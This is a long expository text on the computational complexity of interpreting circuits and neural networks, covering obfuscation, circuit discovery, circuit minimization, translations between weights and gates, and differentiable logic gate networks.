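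The property "exactly five" illustrates how such proofs work. Take any circuit C with at least three inputs and build a circuit D with one extra input. When the extra input is 1, D outputs whatever C outputs. When it is 0, D outputs 1 for five chosen patterns of the other inputs and 0 for the rest. Then

count(D) = 5 + count(C)

and D has exactly five such inputs only if C has none. A fast test for "exactly five" would therefore solve satisfiability.

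The same trick does not work for "an odd number". If C outputs 1 for two inputs, then D outputs 1 for seven, which is odd, just as it would be if C never output 1. The trick is reliable only if C outputs 1 for at most one input, which is the restriction that defines UP. Nobody knows whether UP is easier than NP. But Hemaspaandra and Rothe note in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* that every nontrivial counting property is hard for NP or coNP if the translation between problems may use random numbers.

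The result is much narrower than Rice's theorem. Whether a circuit adds two numbers is not a counting property, because shuffling the rows of its truth table would keep the count, but the circuit would no longer add. Checking for addition is still hard in general, because it is an equivalence question. Some properties of a circuit's function are easy to decide. *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of whether the output is the same for all zeros as for all ones, which takes two simulations to check. The result also does not cover properties of the netlist itself, such as whether it contains a loop.

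Impagliazzo and colleagues study a bolder conjecture, the Black-Box Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, if a fast program can answer a yes-or-no question about a circuit's function from the netlist, then a fast program can also answer it by choosing inputs and observing outputs, knowing only a limit on the circuit's size. If the hypothesis is true, then P ≠ NP, because a program that can only test inputs may need about 2^n tests to learn whether the output is ever 1.

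The hypothesis was still open in 2017. Impagliazzo and colleagues showed that certain strong counterexamples to it would give an unexpectedly fast way to solve satisfiability. They took this as some evidence that the hypothesis would be hard to refute.

Netlists can still be useful to a reader even if the Black-Box Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is about methods that work for every circuit, whereas LOCA and DANA search for registers and other structure that designed circuits usually have.

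### Rewriting a circuit so that nobody can read it

A reader of the circuit with the secret code can at least see that there is a code, but cryptographers have found a way to hide that as well. An obfuscator is a program that rewrites a circuit so that it computes the same function but is hard to understand. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) constructs one that guarantees that if two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient program can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

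It follows that the obfuscated circuit reveals no more than any other circuit of the original's size and function. For example, a neat adder made of similar columns may have the same size and function as a circuit whose gates are tangled beyond recognition. If a reader had an efficient method for recovering the columns from the obfuscated adder, it would have to give the same result for the obfuscated tangle, or else it would tell the two apart. Anyone with the tangled circuit could therefore learn just as much by obfuscating it and applying the method.

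Obfuscation can also hide the fact that a secret code exists. Suppose a circuit that always outputs 0 is padded with useless gates until it is as large as the circuit that checks whether G(x) = y. If y is random, the two circuits almost certainly compute the same function, so no efficient test can distinguish their obfuscated versions. If y = G(s), no efficient test can distinguish y from a random number, so the obfuscated versions remain indistinguishable. A designer could therefore use s as a secret code to switch off the heater's warning, and no efficient inspection of the obfuscated gates would reveal it.

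The guarantee has limits. Anyone can still run the obfuscated circuit, so a reader who tries a few sums on an adder will soon suspect what it is, and a reader with a three-input circuit can write out its eight-row truth table. Complete secrecy is impossible in general because, as Impagliazzo and colleagues recount, for some functions every circuit reveals something that a person could not efficiently learn from its inputs and outputs alone. Mazor and Pass (2024) point out in *Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia* that the obfuscated circuit is also larger than the original.

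Jain and colleagues' construction depends on four assumptions about problems that researchers have studied for years. The first is that large systems of linear equations are hard to solve when nearly every equation is slightly wrong, and the second is that they are hard to solve when a few equations are completely wrong. The third concerns a problem in a type of algebraic group that cryptographers use widely. The fourth is that there is a pseudorandom generator in which each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits. Earlier constructions needed assumptions invented for the purpose, and several of those turned out to be false.

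A large quantum computer would break the construction. In *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) say the main open question in the field is whether any obfuscator of this kind can withstand quantum computers. Many of the assumptions behind the existing candidates have already failed.

Obfuscating a circuit requires no assumptions if speed doesn't matter. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025), a paper on quantum circuits, describes a method for ordinary circuits that lists all circuits of the given size in alphabetical order and outputs the first one that computes the right function. The method turns any two equivalent circuits of the same size into the same circuit, which retains no trace of how their designers organized them. The search would take far too long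 for all but tiny circuits.

If the assumptions of Jain and colleagues hold, discrete logic does not guarantee legibility, because a circuit can be exact and fully visible and still be illegible to any reader with realistic resources. This is only weak evidence about how legible a trained circuit will be, since an obfuscator scrambles a circuit deliberately and carefully, and there is no reason to think that gradient descent does anything similar.

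### The same questions for neural networks

Barceló and colleagues used complexity theory to compare the interpretability of different kinds of model, all of which take binary inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. They called one kind more interpretable than another if certain questions about its decisions are easier to answer in the worst case.

One of their questions is whether the values of a few inputs are enough to determine the output. For example, in the room where the heater's limit is 63, a 1 in the digit worth 64 is a sufficient reason for the warning, because it puts the total over the limit whatever the other seven digits are.

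The simplest discrete model in the comparison is a free binary decision diagram, a flow chart that tests one input at a time and never tests the same input twice on one path. Decision trees are a special case.

| Question about a decision | Decision diagram | Single neuron | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the output? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular input values fix the output? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
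| Are there k or fewer input values that fix the output? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the rest give 1? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Unrestricted circuits belong in the last column, so these results do not favour discrete models in general. Barceló and colleagues prove that a fast program can turn any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates into an equivalent neural network. For example, an AND gate with inputs x and y becomes a neuron that computes max(0, x + y − 1). A network can also be turned into a circuit, because gates can do a neuron's arithmetic. Both translations increase the model's size at most polynomially, so questions about how the output depends on the inputs are equally hard, in this sense, for networks and circuits.

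Decision diagrams are easier to analyze because they restrict logic so that no path tests the same input twice. A program can therefore count the inputs that give 1 by working backwards from the ends of the flow chart, averaging the shares of ones for the two possible answers at each step. In a circuit, one input can reach the same gate by many routes, which is why the AND gate's share of ones could not be calculated from the shares of its inputs.

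The restriction can make a representation much larger. For some functions, such as multiplication, ordered decision diagrams (which test the inputs in the same order on every path) grow exponentially with the number of digits, while a circuit of gates stays small. Someone who wants models that are easy to answer questions about might still do better to restrict how the logic fits together than only to make it discrete.

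Barceló and colleagues do not present their measure as the right definition of interpretability. They note that most definitions involve human judgement, and that their own results depend on which question is asked. Their measure counts a decision diagram with a million nodes as interpretable, though no person could understand the whole diagram.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually want to know which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study this problem for networks of ordinary neurons. They use "circuit" to mean a subset of the network's neurons, or a subnetwork.

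Finding a subnetwork of limited size that gives the same output as the whole network is NP-complete for a single known input. It is Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the subnetwork has to match the network on all inputs. Two related problems are also NP-hard: finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, and finding a small set that changes the output when a researcher replaces its activity with activity recorded on another input. All these problems stay hard even when the network has few layers, and no fast program can reliably find approximate solutions unless standard assumptions in complexity theory are false.

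A subnetwork often imitates the full model on the test examples but fails on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think it helps to explain this that matching the model on one input is an easier problem than matching it on all inputs. A method that checks a subnetwork on a list of examples solves the easier problem.

Adolfi and colleagues also found that some useful questions are easy to answer. A fast program can find the neurons that respond strongly to every example in one list and weakly to every example in another. It can also find a subnetwork that reproduces the output for one input and contains at least one necessary neuron. One way is to switch off neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restore the last one. The subnetwork may still contain many unnecessary neurons. They suggest that popular methods, which similarly remove components step by step, give interesting results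 because they solve this easier problem.

Their proofs are about neurons and do not automatically apply to gates. Translating a network into gates preserves its outputs, but one neuron becomes hundreds of gates, so a small set of neurons need not correspond to a small set of gates. More recent work has turned to methods that come with proofs, such as the automated search for subnetworks in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

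### Why engineers can check very large circuits

Checking whether two circuits are equivalent is coNP-complete, but engineers routinely prove equivalence for industrial circuits with millions of gates, for instance to confirm after synthesis that the netlist still does what the RTL specifies. They could not do this if the worst case were typical.

These checks succeed because the two circuits are related. Suppose one 32-bit adder uses the five-gate design from the full adder example and another uses nine NAND gates per column. Comparing only the final outputs would mean reasoning about all 64 inputs at once. A checker can instead simulate both circuits on random inputs and look for internal signals that always have the same value, such as the carries out of the lowest column. It proves that these two carries are equal, which involves only a few gates, and then treats them as one signal. This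 makes the next column just as easy, and after 32 small proofs the checker has shown that the circuits are equivalent.

The method depends on many such meeting points, all the way from the inputs to the outputs, so it works much less well if the two circuits compute the same result in different ways. Two multipliers that add their partial products in different orders may agree on very few internal signals, and they are notoriously hard to compare with general-purpose checkers. Related designs also usually have matching names or positions for their inputs and registers. Azriel and colleagues stress that equivalence checking requires knowing which inputs correspond, and that otherwise it has to consider every possible order of the inputs.

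An analyst with an unknown chip has no second circuit to compare it with. Before using a checker, the analyst has to guess what the chip might compute, write that guess as a circuit, and match its inputs to the chip's. If the guess is wrong, the checker returns an input on which the two circuits differ, but that input may not suggest a better guess. The speed of industrial checking is therefore good evidence that people can confirm a correct description of a large designed circuit, but much weaker evidence that they can find one.

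AI agents have reduced this difference because they are good at guessing. In LOCA, the agents' code serves as the reference design, and its registers correspond to flip-flops in the netlist, so the two circuits can be compared at those points. A sum of 13 products, as in RTLREX's largest circuit, is a natural guess. When a circuit has no short description, or none that resembles anything the agent has seen, the checker has no correct guess to confirm.

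### From designed circuits to trained ones

Complexity theory has no agreed definition of a typical circuit, so the claim that real circuits are easier to analyze than the worst case rests mainly on experience, which is extensive for designed circuits. Their designers had to understand them, test them and divide the work among teams, which left regularities that programs such as DANA exploit.

Azriel and colleagues observe that most research leaves aside control logic, which makes up few of the gates but is likely to contain more of the information about what the chip does. A method that identifies 90% of the gates may therefore explain much less than 90% of the circuit.

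Adolfi and colleagues consider whether training gives networks an internal structure that makes the hard questions easy in practice. They say the evidence so far is against this, because existing methods often disagree with one another and find subnetworks that fail on new inputs. This evidence is suggestive, but it does not prove that trained networks are hard to analyze, because a poor method can fail on an easy problem.

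The evidence also comes from networks of neurons, not from circuits of trained gates. The worst-case results leave many possibilities open for trained circuits. A trained circuit might contain repeated, separable parts that a solver or an agent could exploit. Or it might compute its answers through thousands of overlapping signals that match nothing in a library, even if no one obfuscated it.

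## Why finding the smallest circuit is hard, and why small is not always clear

Someone faced with thousands of gates might try to simplify the circuit before reading it. Long algebraic expressions can sometimes be shortened, and synthesis programs routinely delete gates that do nothing. Reducing a trained circuit to the fewest gates that compute the same function might make the function obvious, but only if a program could find that smallest circuit and it were easier to read than the original.

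### Starting from a circuit

People use "circuit minimization" for two different problems. In one, the program starts from a circuit, and in the other, it starts from a complete truth table. The truth table can be far larger than the circuit. For the 32-bit adder, the circuit has 160 gates and the truth table has 2^64 rows.

Someone reading a netlist already has the circuit, but finding the smallest equivalent circuit is coNP-hard. A circuit never outputs 1 exactly when its smallest equivalent is the constant 0, which has no gates. A fast program that always found the smallest equivalent would therefore decide whether a circuit can ever output 1.

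The problem is probably harder than this suggests. A circuit can shrink to 100 gates if *some* circuit of 100 gates agrees with it on *all* inputs, and this is the pattern of the class Σ₂ᵖ. Minimization is as hard as anything in that class for formulas, which are circuits where each gate feeds only one other gate, so a result needed twice must be computed twice. Umans (1998), in *The Minimum Equivalent DNF Problem and Shortest Implicants*, proved this for formulas that consist of an OR of several ANDs. Buchfuhrer and Umans (2008), in *The Complexity of Boolean Formula Minimization*, extended it to formulas of AND, OR and NOT with any number of layers. Netlists often share gates, so these theorems don't cover them, but the two-line argument still shows that minimizing circuits with shared gates is coNP-hard.

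### Starting from a truth table

In the Minimum Circuit Size Problem (MCSP), a program receives a complete truth table and a number s, and must decide whether some circuit with at most s gates computes the table. The problem is in NP, because one can check a proposed circuit by running it on every row. Efficiency is measured relative to the length of the table, so a fast method for MCSP could help with a block of 20 inputs, whose table has about a million rows, but would be useless for the 32-bit adder.

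| What the program receives | What it must find | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| A formula | The smallest equivalent formula | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A circuit | The smallest equivalent circuit | coNP-hard |
| A complete truth table with one output | The smallest circuit | In NP, and nobody knows whether it is NP-hard |
| A complete truth table with several outputs | The smallest circuit | NP-hard |
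| A truth table with blank rows | The smallest circuit that fits the filled rows | NP-hard |
| A complete truth table with one output | The smallest OR of ANDs | NP-hard |

The open case is less relevant to machine learning than the related cases. A training set is a partial truth table, because it gives the correct output for only some inputs. Finding the smallest circuit that fits a training set is therefore NP-hard.

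*Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (2025) recounts that the first hardness proof for tables with blanks assumed the exponential time hypothesis, and that a later proof, which uses random numbers, does not need it. The later proof became important when OpenAI disproved the hypothesis in October 2026. Other results have only recently gained such a replacement, if they have one at all. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026), which concerns circuits without NOT gates, came out only three months before the hypothesis was disproved. Computational Complexity points out that results that relied on the hypothesis may still be true, but they now need another proof.

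### What is known about the open case

*Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* (Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets, 2026) calls the NP-hardness of MCSP a major open problem that has resisted every attempt since at least the 1970s. An NP-hardness proof would show that MCSP is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Even without one, few people expect a fast method for MCSP, because none exists if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them.

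One reason no one has proved that the minimum circuit size problem (MCSP) is NP-hard may be that the usual kind of proof cannot work. Nearly all NP-hardness proofs translate solutions in both directions. For MCSP, this would mean that anyone who found a small circuit for a certain truth table could use it to work out how to satisfy some Boolean formula. Mazor and Pass showed that no such proof exists for a version of MCSP where the task is only to tell whether the smallest circuit is small or much larger, provided that indistinguishability obfuscation and certain one-way functions exist.

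Ilango (2023), in *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle*, proves that MCSP is hard when circuits can use a random oracle, a component that answers each query with random bits and always gives the same answer to the same query. In this setting, a program for MCSP could also solve the NP-hard problem of choosing as few points as possible so that every listed group contains one of them. Ilango calls this the strongest evidence yet that MCSP is NP-complete. Ordinary circuits have no random oracle, but replacing it with a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a fixed way, gives many candidates for a proof about them. Nobody has shown that any of these candidates works.

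In 2025 Hirahara and Ilango proved that it is hard to find the size of the smallest ordinary circuit for a function, even to within a constant factor. Their proof needs three assumptions, which Goldberg and colleagues describe as very strong but plausible. One is that secure cryptographic proofs of a certain type exist, and the other two are that certain problems need very large circuits. The proof also relies on translating one problem into another, which takes somewhat longer than polynomial time.

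Goldberg and colleagues study a problem closer to a reader's situation. The program receives a circuit that produces the table's rows in scrambled order, rather than the table itself, so the input can be short even when the table is enormous. The program must distinguish functions that have a small circuit from functions that no circuit, even a far larger one, can predict noticeably better than guessing. This is NP-hard under the assumptions that a strong form of obfuscation exists and that no system for writing logical proofs is close to the best one for every true statement. The second assumption guarantees that suitable hard statements exist but gives no way to find them, so the proof shows that a translation exists, but nobody can write it down.

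AI systems settled several famous questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but the status of MCSP does not seem to have changed. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science from OpenAI's October release, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and none of them is about circuit minimization. *All reports in year 2026* (2026), from the complexity theory preprint server ECCC, lists nearly a hundred reports from October and November, with no announcement that MCSP is NP-hard. If P equalled NP, fast programs would exist for every problem in the table above, but P versus NP was also still open on 3 December, when Fortnow advised new readers of his blog, Computational Complexity, not to expect AI to settle it soon (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026).

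### Most functions have no short circuit

Nearly all functions have no small circuit, so even a perfect minimizer could not help with them. Claude Shannon showed this for relay circuits in 1949 with a counting argument that works equally well for gates.

Consider functions of 20 inputs. The truth table has 2^20 = 1,048,576 rows, and each row can hold 0 or 1, so there are 2^1,048,576 functions. Now count the circuits with s two-input gates. Each gate computes one of sixteen functions, and each of its two wires comes from one of the 20 inputs or one of the s gates. If the last gate provides the output, the number of circuits is at most

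(16 · (s + 20)²)^s

For s = 30,000, each gate has about 14.4 billion options, or 2^33.75, so there are at most about 2^1,012,400 circuits. The functions of 20 inputs outnumber them by a factor of more than 2^36,000. The count includes smaller circuits, since they can be padded with useless gates. Almost every function of 20 inputs therefore needs more than 30,000 gates. The bound on the number of circuits reaches the number of functions at about 31,000 gates. Treating circuits that differ only in how their gates are numbered as the same circuit raises that figure to about 50,000.

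Writing down 31,000 gates at 34 bits each takes as much space as the truth table, so for most functions a circuit description is hardly any shorter than the table itself.

The argument proves that such functions are common but doesn't identify one. In October 2026, Mishra and Santhanam proved a new record lower bound for a specified function, in a report listed by ECCC. They showed that it needs at least about 3.5 gates per input, up from 3.1. For a function of 20 inputs, that rate gives a bound of 70 gates, far below 31,000. Someone with a messy circuit of 5,000 gates will therefore rarely be able to prove that it can't be made much smaller, even when it can't.

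### Why learned functions may be exceptions

If a function's outputs are random, a learner who sees 10,000 rows of its truth table learns nothing about the other million. A model that predicts well on new inputs must rely on some regularity in the function, and regularity allows a shorter description. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys the results that make this connection precise. In its terms, a small circuit is a compressed truth table, and running the circuit on any input recovers the row for that input.

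A rough calculation shows why a trained model cannot be a typical function. If a model with 20 binary inputs and one output learns from 10,000 examples of 21 bits each, its training set takes 210,000 bits. The training set, the training program and its random seed are enough to retrain the model and write out its truth table, which takes about a million bits. Unless the program is very long, the three together describe the table in roughly a fifth of the space, and only a tiny fraction of functions have so short a description.

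This description does not help a reader, because it reproduces the model without explaining it. It also does not guarantee a circuit with few gates. A trained logic gate network, however, is itself a circuit of known size, and that size may be well below Shannon's figure.

Under standard cryptographic conjectures, some small circuits produce outputs that no efficient learner can predict from examples. Learned functions are therefore a special group even among functions with small circuits. They may have further regularities that a reader could use, but the theory does not establish that a person would recognize them.

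### How optimizers shrink circuits in practice

Fortnow remarks in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that people used to give up on a problem once they knew it was NP-complete, but good tools now solve or approximate many practical cases. Circuit optimizers, for example, routinely shrink very large netlists by settling for a smaller circuit rather than searching for the smallest one.

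A common method is local rewriting. A program first turns the circuit into AND gates and inverters, then goes from gate to gate, looking at small regions with at most four inputs. There are only 65,536 functions of four inputs, and they fall into 222 kinds if the order of the inputs and any inversions are ignored, so the program can keep a table of good small circuits for all of them. It replaces a region whenever a stored circuit would leave fewer gates in total, reusing gates that already exist elsewhere in the netlist where it can. It makes several passes and stops when no replacement helps.

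Every replacement preserves the function, so the result is equivalent to the original, but it is minimal only in the sense that no small region has a better version in the table. Suppose a circuit feeds the same inputs to two 32-bit multipliers that add their partial products in different orders, and outputs 1 if their results differ. The results never differ, so the smallest equivalent circuit is the constant 0. Local rewriting will still leave thousands of gates, because each small region is a sensible piece of a multiplier with nothing to remove. Removing those gates would require proving that the two multipliers always agree, which is one of the hardest comparisons for general-purpose checkers.

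A program can also get stuck when it would have to make a circuit larger before it could make it much smaller. Engineers reduce this problem by alternating between several methods, some of which temporarily add gates. This often shrinks the circuit further, but it doesn't guarantee the smallest possible circuit, and usually nobody can tell how much smaller that circuit would be.

Synthesis programs also optimize for speed, and will add gates to make a circuit faster. They aren't designed to make circuits readable. This may partly explain why the synthesis tools in LOCA's comparison produced less compact code than the AI agents did.

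### A smaller circuit that is harder to explain

To make the iPhone netlist readable, Klix and colleagues split up the look-up tables that served two purposes, which increased the gate count by 450. Saving gates often means using one gate for several purposes, and a reader then has to keep all of them in mind.

Matrix multiplication is a good example because both the larger and the smaller circuit are well understood. A matrix is a grid of numbers. Let the first matrix have the rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second the rows (e, f) and (g, h). Their product has four entries:

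```
top left     = a·e + b·g
top right    = a·f + b·h
bottom left  = c·e + d·g
bottom right = c·f + d·h
```

Each entry in the product of two matrices combines a row of the first with a column of the second. If the numbers are single bits, AND can serve as multiplication and XOR as addition. For two 64-by-64 matrices, each of the 4,096 entries then takes 64 AND gates and 63 XOR gates, for a total of 520,192 gates. We can say what any of the AND gates does. For example, one computes the ninth term of the entry in row 3, column 5.

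In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to manage with seven multiplications instead of eight. With XOR as addition, it looks like this:

```
p1 = (a + d)·(e + h)        top left     = p1 + p4 + p5 + p7
p2 = (c + d)·e              top right    = p3 + p5
p3 = a·(f + h)              bottom left  = p2 + p4
p4 = d·(g + e)              bottom right = p1 + p2 + p3 + p6
p5 = (a + b)·h
p6 = (c + a)·(e + f)
p7 = (b + d)·(g + h)
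```

For single bits, this takes 25 gates instead of 12. But the letters can also stand for blocks of a larger matrix, and multiplying two blocks takes far more gates than adding them. Dividing the 64-by-64 matrices this way three times and multiplying the remaining 8-by-8 blocks by the ordinary rule gives a circuit of 436,416 gates, 16% fewer than before.

A reader will have trouble saying what p1 is for in the smaller circuit. Multiplied out, it contains a·h and d·e, which are not part of any entry of the result. Other products contain the same terms, which cancel when the circuit adds everything up. The circuit also uses each of p1 through p5 for two entries. A reader can study one entry of the ordinary circuit on its own, but in the smaller circuit has to follow products that serve other entries too, and needs the algebra to see why the unwanted terms disappear.

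An experienced analyst might recognize Strassen's seven formulas, because they have been in textbooks for decades and recur at every level of the division. A true minimum found by computer might have no recurring pattern, which would make it harder to understand than Strassen's circuit.

Later methods save more operations on very large matrices but are harder to follow. The number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as a power of n. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) traces the best known exponent from 3 for the ordinary rule to 2.807 for Strassen's method and 2.371177 in August 2026. In October, OpenAI lowered it to 2.25. By early November, ECCC had listed two papers by other researchers, Shpilka and Li, written to explain how the new method works.

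### Shortness in gates and shortness in operations

Many researchers still see a short description of something as a sign that one has found its structure. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira take this view of data in general. The matrix example is compatible with it if "short" does not mean "few gates".

Their survey measures an object's description by the length of the shortest program that produces the object, called its Kolmogorov complexity. Unlike a circuit, a program can contain loops, so the ordinary rule for multiplying matrices takes a single line of code for matrices of any size. The circuit for that rule grows from 520,192 gates for 64-by-64 matrices to about two billion for 1,000-by-1,000. Strassen's method takes fewer gates but more lines of code, so which method is smaller depends on the measure. People find the ordinary rule, which has the shorter program, easier to explain.

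Similarly, if an optimizer removed a few gates from the 32-bit adder by treating some columns differently, the smaller circuit would take longer to explain, because the reader could no longer understand all thirty-two columns by studying one. The measure R from the LOCA experiments, which leaves additions out of its count, is closer to program length. A high R went with more accurate answers about a circuit.

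The number of operations in a description still depends on which operations one allows. A plus sign is a good abbreviation because readers know what addition is. A language with a command for "run this trained model" would describe the model in one word without explaining how it works. One can translate any language into another by adding a translator of fixed length, so the choice of language hardly matters for a very long object. But for a circuit of a few hundred gates, the translator may be longer than the rest of the description.

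A short program can also be very hard to understand. Any output of the previous section's pseudorandom generator has a short description, yet no efficient method can distinguish it from random noise. An explanation in familiar operations is usually short, but we can't claim more than that, because many short descriptions are not explanations.

Measuring description length instead of circuit size does not make the search easier. No program can compute the length of the shortest description for every string. If we consider only descriptions that run within a given time, the problem is in NP, but like MCSP it has no efficient solution if one-way functions exist. In October 2026, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira still listed its NP-completeness as unknown. They also distinguish between recognizing that a short description exists and finding one, and a reader needs the description itself.

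LOCA and RTLREX do not search for the smallest circuit, because they accept a proven description in familiar operations whether or not a shorter one exists.

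## What happens when weights are exchanged for gates

A program can quickly turn a neural network into a circuit of gates, or a circuit into a neural network. These translations show how much of the difficulty of reading a model could depend on whether it is built from gates or weights. Circuits that come directly from training are a separate case, which the fourth premise covers.

### From weights to gates

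Engineers often round a finished network's weights to eight bits, which they call quantizing it. Multiplying an eight-bit input by an eight-bit weight then works like long multiplication on paper. Sixty-four AND gates multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which gives eight shifted rows. Adding the rows takes 48 full adders with five gates each and eight half adders, which add two digits without an incoming carry, with two gates each:

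64 + 48·5 + 8·2 = 320

A neuron with 1,000 inputs adds up 1,000 of these products. If the circuit adds them in pairs, then adds the sums in pairs, and so on, the additions take about 82,000 gates, or 82 per weight. A layer of 1,000 such neurons has a million weights and needs about 400 million gates, roughly 80,000 times as many as the iPhone chip. Negative numbers and the function f change the total only a little.

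Chip designers can avoid most of these gates by building a single multiplier and an accumulator, a register that adds one product to its total at each clock tick. The accumulator needs 26 bits and an adder of about 130 gates. About 450 gates, plus control logic, can then compute the whole layer one weight at a time. A reader could understand this circuit completely and still know nothing about the model, because the weights are stored in memory and the same gates would work for any other network. Klix and colleagues found a similar problem in the iPhone chip's four multiply-add units, whose purpose at any moment depended on the data they received.

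Building the weights into the gates makes the circuit specific to one model, but also lets it be smaller. Multiplying by 0 takes no gates. Multiplying by 4 takes only wires, since it shifts the binary digits two places, and multiplying by 5 takes one addition, because 5x = 4x + x. A random eight-bit weight contains four 1s on average, so it needs three additions, or about 120 gates instead of 320. That roughly halves the size of the layer.

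The smaller layer is harder to reverse engineer than the original network, where a reader could at least look up each weight. If two neurons both need 5x, a synthesis program will compute it once and use it twice. Like the heater limits of 127, 100 and 63, the weights turn into differently shaped pieces of wiring, and some no longer have any gates of their own.

In *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of translation on BERT, an early language model with about 109 million weights. They built a multiplier for eight-bit floating-point numbers from 240 AND terms and checked it on all 64,516 pairs of finite numbers. They then used it for every multiplication in BERT's attention, the part of the model that passes information between words. The model's predictions stayed the same on every validation and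 test example, but the change did not make BERT legible.

### From gates to weights

The reverse translation is shorter. The neuron h = max(0, x + y − 1), which computes x AND y, also gives the other common gates, because x OR y equals x + y − h, and x XOR y equals x + y − 2h. Fojcik, Zioma and Armaitis (2025), in *LILogic Net*, write all sixteen two-input functions in the form

c1 + c2·x + c3·y + c4·x·y

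where each c is a small whole number. For bits, x·y is the same as h, so one neuron is enough for any gate.

The 32-bit adder therefore becomes a network of 160 neurons, plus some that only pass values on to later layers. Every signal is still exactly 0 or 1, and the thirty-two columns are still there. The network is about as easy to read as the original adder, even though it consists of weights.

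*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) puts this into practice. Its training method first learns a circuit, then compiles it into a neural network and records which neurons implement each gate. The paper proves that the network and the circuit agree on all binary inputs, but notes that this doesn't guarantee the learned rule is correct for inputs outside the training data.

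Quantized networks and circuits can be translated into each other quickly, so an efficient method for explaining any circuit would also work on any quantized network, and vice versa. Researchers might have to translate the explanation back, for example from "these gates multiply by 93" to "this weight is 93", but that step is routine. So exchanging weights for gates cannot make the general problem easy unless it was already easy for weights.

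This argument applies only to methods that work on every circuit. It leaves open whether the circuits people train in practice are easier to read than the neural networks they train. A translated layer has hundreds of gates per weight, but a model trained as a circuit may need far fewer gates for the same job. A method could also work on most trained circuits and fail on circuits translated from neural networks.

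### A language model rewritten as rules

Li and colleagues also tried to keep a model's behaviour without its arithmetic. They converted two small language models, BERT and DistilGPT2, into circuits that sort tweets into four emotions. At every layer of these circuits, each word piece is in one of a limited number of states. Attention selects some of the other word pieces by comparing small whole-number scores, and rules then determine the next state from the states of the selected pieces. The researchers started with the last layer and, after each conversion, retrained the remaining neural layers to suit the circuit above them.

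The DistilGPT2 circuit classified 66.5% of the test tweets correctly, compared with 74.7% for the original model. A much simpler model that only adds up one weight per word piece reached 64.0%. A second version of the circuit also replaced the scores with rules, so every step before the final vote was a rule. That version should be easier to read, but it reached only 57.4%. With BERT, the first version reached 70.0%, compared with 77.8% for the original model.

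Li and colleagues examined one decision of the DistilGPT2 circuit in detail. The circuit classified a tweet about being exhausted enough to cry, with a crying emoji, as sadness. It had assigned the emoji to a particular state, partly because two attention heads (separate units that each select words) had selected "cry". The state assigned to "cry" also contained pieces of "depression" and "anxiety", so it seems related to distress. This explanation depends on a relation between words, which the simple word-weight model could not express.

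It is far from complete, though. Seventy-three conditions contributed to the decision, and the three the researchers discuss account for 471 of the 1,909 points by which sadness beat joy. The points are whole-number votes, one for each condition and emotion, so the last step is still a weighted sum. The states also had no names, so the researchers had to look at which words fell into each one, much as others do with the units of an ordinary neural network.

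The circuit also gave the same answer as the original DistilGPT2 on only 69.5% of the test tweets, so an explanation of the circuit may not apply to the original model. The exact translation avoids this problem because it leaves the model unchanged, but it is less readable and explains nothing by itself.

### How a logic gate network learns

Training a circuit from the start avoids the translation. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues, 2022) showed how to do this with gradient descent. Gradient descent normally can't handle gates because it works by small adjustments, and an AND gate can't become slightly more like an OR gate.

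The method first wires the gates at random. Each gate receives two signals from the previous layer, and this wiring never changes. Training sets only the function of each gate, and while it runs, every gate is a mixture of all sixteen possible functions. Signals can take any value between 0 and 1, so each function becomes a formula that works for all of these values. For example, a AND b becomes a·b, and a XOR b becomes a + b − 2·a·b.

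Sixteen adjustable numbers w1 to w16 determine the mixture. A formula called softmax turns them into shares that add up to 1:

p_i = e^(w_i) / (e^(w_1) + … + e^(w_16))

The gate's output is the average of the sixteen functions' results, weighted by their shares. Gradient descent can then gradually raise one function's share and lower the others. After training, each gate keeps only the function with the largest share, which leaves an ordinary circuit.

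To classify images into ten classes, the method divides the gates in the last layer into ten groups, one per class, counts the 1s in each group, and picks the class with the highest count. With a hundred gates per class, the count can range from 0 to 100, whereas a single gate could output only 0 or 1.

The finished circuit differs slightly from the model that gradient descent improved, because rounding can change what a gate does. In an example from *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2026), a gate's shares are 0.4 for "pass on a", 0.3 for "pass on b" and 0.3 for "a OR b". For the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, it outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, which is closest to OR, but rounding picks "pass on a" because it has the largest share. In the original experiments on handwritten digits, these errors reduced accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, but they can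 become serious in deep networks.

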